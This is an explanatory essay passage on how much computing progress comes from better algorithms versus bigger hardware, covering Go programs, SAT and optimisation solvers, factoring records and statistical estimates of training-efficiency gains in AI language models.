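A reader commenting on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* reported that KataGo held a rank of 5 dan on the Online Go Server while running on one ordinary processor core with a single playout per move. The reader also claimed that old programs could not reach that rank even on large computing clusters. The comment included no match results, but the claim is plausible for programs from before tree search. Pachi, which simulated 100,000 games per move, ranked 2 dan on KGS, although ranks on the two sites are not strictly comparable.

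The same reader doubted that this was progress in algorithms. Tree search was already old, and the reader thought Go programs had improved mainly because new hardware made neural networks practical. Nobody could have trained such a network on a computer from 20 years earlier.

Wu's results partly answer this objection, because KataGo reduced the compute needed for training as well as for play. But on a computer 500 times slower than one of Wu's GPUs, 1.4 GPU-years of training would still take 700 years. The strongest networks needed far more. By 2022, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's latest networks had used the equivalent of over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as much as Wu's original run.

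In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra training reduces the compute needed during play when the software stays the same. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved copies at many stages of training. On the largest board, he then let the copies search from 1 to 512 positions per move and looked for combinations of training and search that gave equal strength. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed to play at the same strength about 15-fold, until the search was down to a single position.

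At that rate, about 50 times more training cuts the compute needed for play 100-fold. Testing the two networks on the same computer would show a hundredfold improvement, even though the algorithm was the same. Jones had expected training to be a poor substitute for search, because search seemed to take so much less compute. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it may meet. The rate comes from small boards and may not hold for Go, but the one-core KataGo example clearly involves the same kind of trade between training and search.

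### A jump that needed large training runs

Go programs improved far more abruptly than chess engines. Crazy Stone, one of the strongest programs before AlphaGo, had a rating of about 1,900 on DeepMind's scale. AlphaGo Fan was rated more than 1,200 points higher, a gap worth over five amateur ranks, or more than five years of progress at Grace's rate. AlphaGo Zero added another 2,000 points within two years. In chess, the neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 added 93 points to its rating. Faster playing hardware cannot account for the whole jump in Go, since AlphaGo Zero's network was rated more than 1,100 points above Crazy Stone without using any search.

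Silver and colleagues mention two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that also learned from self-play but reached only a weak amateur level. DeepMind had better network designs, a better training loop, and enough compute to run that loop for millions of games. A record of Go programs run on a fixed computer would show a sudden improvement in software around 2016, but not the training compute that made it possible.

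Later methods, however, reduced the compute that the idea needed. Wu notes that several people have used KataGo's code to train programs from scratch to strong or even top amateur level in days on a single GPU. With those methods, a small laboratory could have come close to the best of the older programs without thousands of chips. But Wu developed them after DeepMind had shown, using far more compute, that self-play worked. Under a cap on training compute, researchers would have had to find the more efficient methods without that demonstration, and the history of Go gives no way to estimate how long that would have taken.

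## Solvers, factoring and other classical algorithms

Many widely used programs, such as solvers, have no trained part. A solver is a general program for one kind of mathematical problem. Running an old solver and a new one on the same computer therefore compares them without any hidden training compute.

Three problems have especially long records. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that a list of logical conditions is met. Engineers use it to check chip designs. Mixed integer programming means finding the cheapest plan that meets a set of linear constraints, where some quantities, such as the number of lorries, must be whole numbers. Without the whole-number requirement, the problem is called linear programming and is much easier. Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number,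 and RSA encryption relies on its difficulty.

### Grace's six areas

Grace covered all three problems in her 2013 report, along with chess and Go, physics simulations and machine learning. She wanted to know how fast an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on its algorithms. She gathered contest results, lists of records and developers' own charts rather than running programs herself. Where hardware had changed, she tried to subtract its contribution. She concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from better hardware. At that rate, if better hardware doubled performance ten times, better algorithms would double it another five to ten times.

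Some of her best-controlled data come from the SAT solving competition, which used the same hardware in 2007 and 2009 and a slightly newer processor in 2011. For 189 problems that appeared in consecutive contests, the best solving time fell by an average of 35 per cent in two years, or 19 per cent a year, a rate that halves the time in about three years. Her summary gives a lower range of 5 to 15 per cent a year. Solving times fell by 13 per cent a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36 per cent a year from 2009 to 2011, though a few problems took several times longer than before. Problems that had needed more than 100 seconds improved by 24 per cent a year, compared with 9 per cent for those that had needed less than one.

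Grace warned that the data were often noisy and that many of the estimates were probably optimistic, because people write about fields that are improving quickly and may choose flattering examples. She therefore trusted contests more than retrospective studies. For example, the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva had picked problems to illustrate fast progress. One of them took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold gain, though perhaps not on the same hardware. The gain also reflected a real breakthrough, the arrival in 1996 of Grasp, a solver that could learn from its mistakes.

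### New SAT solvers on a 1999 computer

A basic SAT solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A solver like Grasp also works out which guesses caused the contradiction. It then adds a condition that rules out that combination, so it can avoid the same dead end elsewhere in the search.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested how much solvers had improved since then. They ran three recent solvers on a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz processor, and three old ones on a server from 2019. They also ran each solver on the computer of its own era. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved.

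| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer collectively solved 124 problems, as did the old solvers on the new computer. Individually, the new solvers did better, averaging 94 problems against 80. Two decades of software progress therefore helped about as much as two decades of hardware progress, or slightly more. Combining them raised the collective total from 87 to 198, far more than either did alone. Because the new solvers gained more from the faster computer than the old solvers did, any division of the credit between hardware and software is partly arbitrary.

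MapleSat19 won the 2019 contest and solved the most problems on the new computer, yet it was the weakest of the new solvers on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware is part of the reason. This is the kind of adaptation to bigger computers that Christiano wanted to isolate in chess.

The experiment understates hardware progress because every solver used a single processor core, which ignores much of the power of a modern machine. It also understates software progress because it began after the invention of conflict learning, which Grasp already used. To measure the effect of conflict learning, Fichte and colleagues tested two solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the same plain style. The one without conflict learning solved 4 problems on the 2019 computer, while the one with it solved 31 on the 1999 computer. The solver without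 it did, however, solve 45 on the 2019 computer when another program simplified the problems first.

### Optimisation solvers

Companies have paid for linear and mixed integer solvers for decades, so many commercial releases can be compared. Robert Bixby tested successive versions of two solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, on fixed hardware. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with a larger measured gain over the 21 years those versions spanned, but they noted that Bixby was Gurobi's chief executive and had an incentive to show rapid progress. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a version of Bixby's chart covering 1990 to 2019.

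Grace concluded from Bixby's data that some mixed integer solvers had doubled in speed every year, which would amount to a 65,000-fold gain between 1991 and 2007. But *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the CPLEX versions from those two years, which found an average gain of 68-fold.

Time limits probably explain much of the difference. The 1991 version solved 15 per cent of the problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, while the 2007 version solved 67 per cent. A run that stopped at the limit might have needed only a little more time or vastly more. Bixby's chart instead shows the gain from each version to the next, and multiplying those gains gives a much larger total.

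Koch and colleagues ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern PC and compared the fastest solver from each generation on each problem. They separated the problems that old solvers could finish from those they could not. On problems that both generations solved within a day, the new software was about 9 times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for mixed integer programming. They also measured the hardware gain by running unchanged code on a Pentium III and on the modern PC, and found that the modern PC was about 20 times faster.

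In doublings, hardware contributed 4.3, linear programming software 3.2 and mixed integer software 5.6. Relative to hardware, the linear programming gain falls within Grace's range of 50 to 100 per cent, while the mixed integer gain exceeds it. Even so, mixed integer software's 50-fold gain in 20 years is one doubling about every three and a half years, much slower than one a year. That gain also includes some adaptation to hardware, because the new solvers could use eight cores and most of the old ones only one.

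The average covers very different cases. A mixed integer solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. If the answer is 3.4 lorries, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most three and another with at least four, and may have to repeat this thousands of times. Newer solvers need fewer splits because they recognise equivalent plans and add constraints that exclude fractional answers. For one problem, an old solver on the Pentium III examined 28,354 subproblems in 32 hours, while a new solver on the modern PC needed only one and finished in under three seconds.

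The more important change was that new solvers could handle problems the old ones could not. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection within 24 hours on the modern PC, while the new ones typically took under two minutes. Koch and colleagues declined to express this as a speed-up because the result would depend on how they counted failures. Counting each failure as a finish at the time limit gives a 37-fold gain with a one-hour limit and a 335-fold gain with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as a hundred times the 24-hour limit gives an 8,125-fold gain.

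Faster hardware would have helped the old solvers much less. They took between 2 and 24 hours on only 14 problems, so on a computer 12 times faster they would have solved only 14 more within two hours. Koch and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which better algorithms first make a problem solvable, then software and hardware both make solving it faster, and once it is easy, only hardware helps. For mixed integer programming, freezing customers' hardware would therefore have slowed progress much less than freezing software.

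These results may make the new solvers look better than they are, since developers had tuned them on some of the same problem collections. On the other hand, five problems from a 2003 collection were still unsolved despite substantial effort. New entrants have also caught up quickly. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists solvers launched since 2019 by firms including Alibaba and Huawei, and some of these solvers already rank among the top performers.

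### Textbook algorithms

In 2010, President Obama's science advisers wrote that in many areas, gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the evidence for this came from linear programming alone. They took 113 problems from 57 textbooks and searched more than 1,137 research papers for better ways to solve them. Within each "family", meaning all the algorithms for one problem, they compared how the number of steps grows with input size, assuming the worst possible input.

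About half of the families had hardly improved. At the other extreme, 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, usually because a new method replaced one whose running time grew exponentially. The results for the rest depended heavily on input size:

| Items in the input | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
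| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The gain from a better algorithm can grow with the size of the problem, as sorting a list shows. A simple method that compares every item with every other takes about n² steps for n items. A better method splits the list in half repeatedly and merges the sorted pieces, which takes about n log₂ n steps. For 1,000 items, this reduces the number of steps from about 1,000,000 to about 10,000, a 100-fold reduction. For a million items, it reduces the number from about a trillion to about 20 million, a 50,000-fold reduction. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would sort the million items in about 17 minutes with the simple method and a fiftieth of a second with the better one.

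If that improvement had taken 40 years, the yearly rate would be 12 per cent for the short list and 31 per cent for the long one, although the discovery is the same. The improvement is scale-dependent, so someone whose computer had room for only 1,000 items would never have seen the larger gain.

Progress within an algorithm family also tends to come in jumps and can stop for good. One textbook problem is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. The first method, in 1977, took about n³ steps, and by 1982 there was one that took about n. No later method can improve on that rate of growth, because any method has to read all n numbers.

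Worst-case analysis can miss practical progress. Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement, since large inputs remain impractical to solve. They would not count the 50-fold gain in mixed integer programming, because the solvers' worst cases remained exponential. Worst-case analysis can also favor methods that perform poorly in practice. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász*, the ellipsoid method guarantees that the time needed for linear programming won't grow exponentially, but no implementation has performed well. Versions of the older simplex method, which lack that guarantee, produced "astonishing" results.

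### The factoring records of 2026

Grace could not separate the contributions of software and hardware to progress in factoring. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year from the 1970s, but the processor time used to set each record had risen about 10,000-fold since 1990.

The more recent records have the same problem. They are for factoring numbers that the company RSA published as a challenge, each the product of two secret primes. In 2020, a team used the open-source software CADO-NFS to factor one with 250 digits (829 bits). Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, puts the total computation at about 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years.

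That record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). Lu works at the AI company Cognition, and both graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents helped, according to kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's AI model Claude (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026). He used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies around 1,100 GPUs. They had been idle, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

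The two totals are in different units but can be roughly converted. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, estimated in Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (2026) that the 862-bit number would take about three times as much computation as the 829-bit one. The standard formula for the method's running time suggests that an 896-bit number would take about seven times as much as the 829-bit one. With the software and processors of 2020, the 896-bit number would then have taken about 19,000 core-years, so each GPU did the work of roughly 600 of those cores.

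That figure combines at least two effects. A GPU performs far more calculations at once than a processor core, and the new code let the factoring software use that capacity. The code was a pure software gain for anyone who already owned the GPUs, but anyone with only ordinary processors needed new hardware to benefit from it. Running the new code on a GPU from 2020 would help separate the two effects. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the records as faster engineering rather than a mathematical breakthrough.

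The AI agents shortened the programming work, but the 30 GPU-years don't include the compute the agents themselves used. Long-term progress was also slower than the trend Grace found. The record rose from 250 digits to 270 in about six and a half years, or about three digits a year.

Purely algorithmic progress has continued since then. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor keys of that size. The theory has changed even more. In October 2026, Anthropic and others refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the hardest SAT problems need exponentially growing time. Less than a day later, Rousseau (2026) adapted part of the technique in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* to prove a far better worst-case bound for factoring.

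*Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI system Cogentic proved an even stronger bound in November. But the method behind the recent records already seemed to achieve that rate of growth in practice, so the proof made the rate certain without speeding up the computation.

### Do these problems resemble AI?

Researchers study these problems partly because they are easy to measure. In an online discussion of Grace's report, one reader guessed that she had started with areas where data was easily available. Other readers suggested further examples. A 2012 version of Chrome ran a test program 134 times faster than the first release of Firefox, from 2002, on the same hardware. In verifiable computation, which lets a user check work done by someone else's computer, the computation required had reportedly fallen by 20 orders of magnitude in three years.

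Memorable cases like these make progress look faster than it usually is. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises progress in different fields as often equivalent to doubling compute every one to two years, though some fields stagnate. Chess fits that range. Other results imply longer doubling times: about three years for the SAT contests, three and a half for mixed integer programming, and about five for Sherry and Thompson's median algorithm family, even on problems with a million items. Their survey is the best check on the selection problem because they started from textbooks rather than reports of progress. It suggests that solvers have improved faster than most algorithms, despite their slower recent pace.

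Sherry and Thompson's survey doesn't show where AI falls in that range, because it excludes methods that give approximate answers, as neural networks do. An AI model's abilities are also broad and hard to score, unlike a solver's answer, which is either correct or not. Grace expected easily measured qualities to improve faster than vague ones. If so, progress in classical algorithms is too optimistic a guide to progress in AI.

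However, slow progress in these mature fields is weak evidence that AI software will improve slowly, because modern AI may still be in its early, fast period. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Marques-Silva's SAT records also show the largest gains early on.

The effect of problem size seems more likely to carry over. Sherry and Thompson expect better algorithms to matter most in fields with very large datasets, such as machine learning. But hardware growth made such large problems practical. If a cap on compute also stopped AI training runs from growing, it would limit how much researchers could gain from methods that work best at large scale.

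## Statistical estimates of training efficiency in AI models

Running two neural networks on the same computer does not show how efficiently each was trained, so researchers also estimate how much training compute it took to reach a given level of performance in different years. No experiment has held a leading laboratory's training budget fixed for a decade, so most estimates use data from published models, which differ in date, training compute and score. Researchers calculate how much of the improvement the extra compute explains and attribute the rest to better methods.

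### Retraining image classifiers

An early estimate relied more on retraining than on statistics. Hernandez and Brown took public code for AlexNet and about a dozen later networks and trained most of them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted the operations each network needed to match AlexNet, which had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of the images. They calculated this count by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the collection.

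EfficientNet, a network from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a network from 2012, to reach the same accuracy. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density about every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

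The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet came within half a per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the learning steps shrink more smoothly during training, which often made networks look two to four times more efficient. Only AlexNet's developers had tuned their network for this level of accuracy, though, so more tuning could have helped the newer ones.

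The training compute needed to reach the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, fell at a similar pace, halving every 17 months. Efficiency improved much faster in translation. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less training compute.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used a statistical model of published results instead of retraining AI models. They found that the compute needed for image recognition halved about every nine months, according to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They credited better algorithms with 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement in performance, more compute with 30 to 55 per cent and more data with 10 to 30 per cent. These shares are Shapley values, which are calculated by adding the factors in every possible order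 and averaging each one's contribution.

### Adding the date to a scaling law

In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues applied this approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They measured performance by loss, a model's error in predicting text. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one in 20 gives a loss of ln 20, or about 3, and a probability of one in ten gives a loss of about 2.3.

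The researchers collected more than 400 models with results on three standard collections of text. For 231 of them, they had the loss, the publication date, the size of the network and the amount of training text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that other researchers had fitted to large language models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The term with N is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the term with D is the added loss from having too little text. The constants A, B, α and β are fitted to the data. If α is 0.3, for example, doubling the parameters shrinks the N term by 19 per cent.

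Nothing in this formula depends on when someone trained the model. To allow for better methods, the researchers replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the publication date Y:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods make parameters and data more effective. If g is 0.35, a network with one billion parameters performs as well two years after Y₀ as a network with two billion did in Y₀.

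Fitting the formula means finding the constants that best reproduce the recorded losses. Effective parameters then double every ln 2 / g years and effective data every ln 2 / h years. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates add up:

1 / T = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D

where T_N and T_D are the doubling times for parameters and data, and T is the doubling time for effective compute. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

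The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each by leaving out one result at a time and predicting it from the others. Their preferred version put the halving time at 8.4 months. They summarise this as a halving about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. This corresponds to a yearly gain of about 2.8-fold (range 1.8 to 5.3). Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar central estimate but widened the interval to 1.5–17.6 months.

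The training compute used for these models grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. At the estimated pace, better methods were equivalent to a further 22,000-fold increase in compute, but no comparison in the data showed a saving of even 10,000-fold. The researchers doubt that modern methods would let a tiny model match a large one, because some recent inventions may bring little benefit at small scale. Using Shapley values, they attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to more compute and 5 to 40 per cent to better algorithms.

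The transformer accounts for a good part of the algorithmic progress. The researchers estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 46), which equals nearly two years of average progress. When they excluded transformers to estimate how fast other designs had improved, the result was no longer statistically significant.

The study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later improvements, such as training a model to follow instructions or prompting it to reason step by step. It also counts better training text as algorithmic progress, since its formula can't separate the effect of better data from the effect of using data better.

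### One scale for many benchmarks

Newer estimates use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so they also capture the later stages of training. Leading models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, and the record then ends. In December 2025, for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

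score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how steeply scores rise with capability. This has the same form as the Elo formula in chess, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. If several models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how far apart the two are in difficulty.

To separate software from compute, the researchers used the formula C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta models: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The models in each family shared the same methods and data, so the bigger ones were more capable because of compute. The average k was 0.168, using natural logarithms. They then used this value to calculate b for each leading model, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The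 compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

If training compute had stayed constant, capability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, just over half the actual rise of 0.55. The difference between Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 0.3 units.

The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on just 12 models. Llama and Llama 2 imply savings of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, far above the central estimates in earlier work, including the study of compute slowdowns by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no saving to 50-fold a year.

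Ho and colleagues also ran a simpler check that comes closer to holding training compute constant. They grouped models whose training compute lay within a factor of √2 of a reference amount and tracked the best capability in each group over time. The median rise was about 0.4 units a year, which fits the main result. But each group contained only three to ten models, and the rises ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units.

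The sixfold rate is higher than the 2.8-fold rate for predicting text partly because it covers more kinds of improvement. From late 2024, the models that set new records on the scale used for the sixfold rate were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pre-training loss does not measure the gain from this reasoning. Reasoning models also use more compute to produce each answer, which the formula does not count. In 2026, Anson Ho estimated the rate at about tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model.

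The estimate also depends on which models are chosen. The sixfold figure is based on the most capable models of each period, whose developers may have used very large amounts of compute to reach that capability. When Ho and colleagues instead used the models with the best methods for their compute, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

### Catching up with recent models

The highest estimates, from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, are for catch-up progress. They come from an analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025, which used training compute estimates from Epoch AI and an index of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of several scores on the index, the analyst drew a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and calculated a yearly rate from the line's slope. The median rate was 16-fold, and a weighted average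 was 57-fold, which the analyst rounded to 60.

The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. An early model that used compute inefficiently can make the line for a score very steep. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, according to the estimates.

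One critic suspected that the high average came from Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers were widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the analyst removed both models, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted this but still considered the method unreliable because the rates varied so widely. Newer models might also have been trained on more benchmark-like questions, or on some of the benchmark questions themselves.

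The two then forecast how much less compute developers would need after a year to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025. The analyst expected a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold, so they disagreed more about the method than about the likely pace of progress.

Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method on their own data and got a median rate of tenfold, with individual rates from twofold to 400-fold. They considered it less reliable than their main approach and put it in an appendix. The method avoids estimating k from 12 models, but its results depend on which models happened to reach each level first.

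Reducing training compute can also increase the compute needed to run a model. For example, a reasoning model in Alibaba's Qwen family outscored a Qwen model from seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it took more compute to run because it wrote much longer answers. Someone with a fixed stock of machines would have to weigh that extra compute against the training compute saved.

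### Compute and date rise together

The estimates differ by more than a factor of 30:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
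| Anson Ho, 2026 | The whole development process | 10-fold |
| Catch-up analysis | Least compute for each benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Differences in coverage explain part of this range. But the rate would be hard to determine even if everyone measured the same thing, because newer models have usually had more compute as well as better methods. Suppose capability rises by 0.55 units a year while training compute grows fivefold each year. If k is 0.20, compute explains 0.32 units of the rise and software explains the other 0.23, which is equivalent to a threefold reduction in the compute needed. If k is 0.12, compute explains only 0.19 units, and the remaining 0.36 are equivalent to a 20-fold reduction. If training compute grows at a steady rate from older models to newer ones, the data fit both explanations equally well.

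Ho and colleagues saw this problem when they varied how they estimated k. Estimating it from all models at once, regardless of the models' methods, overstates the effect of compute because the bigger models also had better software. That approach gave a saving of about threefold a year, while a regression that estimated the effects of compute and date together gave 20-fold.

In the example, changing k multiplies the saving in compute by more than six, but the yearly rise in capability at constant compute changes only from 0.23 to 0.36 units. The yearly rise matters more under a cap on training compute, and it is also less sensitive to this problem.

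Steven Byrnes (2026) raises a different objection in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He argues that three well-known figures measure different things, although they seem to agree on a halving time of six to eight months. The figures are the eight-month estimate for predicting text, an estimate based on the falling price of running models, and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year.

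Byrnes thinks the eight-month figure mostly reflects scale-dependent improvements. Suppose the transformer's efficiency advantage over older designs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, and developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make them bigger. A statistical study would find a further tenfold algorithmic gain by 2025, although nobody had improved the algorithm since the switch. Byrnes bases the premise that the transformer's advantage grows with scale on the training experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

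Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved training efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30 per cent a year. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from larger training runs gaining more from old inventions, and that part would stop if training compute were capped.

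Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that estimates of software progress can include savings that come from increased scale, but expects this effect to be small in figures from AI companies. In his hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the network for each token, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A comparison of methods from many years apart could include much of that growth in savings. A company that compares its methods with those of a few months earlier would include little of it, because the scale is nearly the same. Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress this way, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check.

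Amodei's fourfold annual rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects double counting. When a company adds chips, the chips may spend more time waiting for data from one another, and the share of their capacity in use might fall from 60 per cent to 40. If engineers bring it back to 60, they achieve a 1.5-fold gain, but an analyst who has already counted the new chips at full capacity would count that gain twice by including it in training efficiency. Estimates based on the number of operations performed in a training run avoid this problem.

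As a rough check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. Leaving out the hardware gives a 100-fold improvement over seven years, or a little under twofold a year. The breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. If it is about right, better data contributed more than better algorithms.

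### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

In December 2026, Anthropic released information that comes closer to showing progress at fixed training compute in a leading laboratory. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

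Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that training compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders expect. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports, from a clarification on social media, that the total includes both pre-training and the later stages of training.

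Kaplan published charts showing that Anthropic's pre-training loss fell over time and its models' overall capability rose. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts run from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. But the statement about 10²⁶ operations covers only released models, so these three may have used more.

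Compute may also have grown while staying below that ceiling. If one model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and its successor took 8 × 10²⁵, both would be below 10²⁶, although compute had quadrupled. With the average k from Ho and colleagues, that increase would add 0.23 units of capability, as much as about nine months of better methods.

The exceptions to "most" could also matter. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, in its Mythos and Fable lines, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov also speculated that a smaller model might be partly distilled from one of these, in which case its own total would omit the teacher's compute. The kind of operation is also unclear. Chips can typically do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and on some new chips the ratio is over four, so the same number of operations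 can take very different amounts of hardware time.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies might have progressed less under the same limit. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs grow little.

The limit of 10²⁶ operations also applied to each model separately, while the compute available for research kept growing. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute was rising about fourfold a year. Some of that compute went to serving customers, but Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

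Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The exponents are assumptions rather than measurements. With them, a company that quadrupled its research compute and kept its labour the same would make software progress about 1.9 times as fast, even if its finished models took no more compute to train.

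## Experiments on whether efficiency gains hold at small scale

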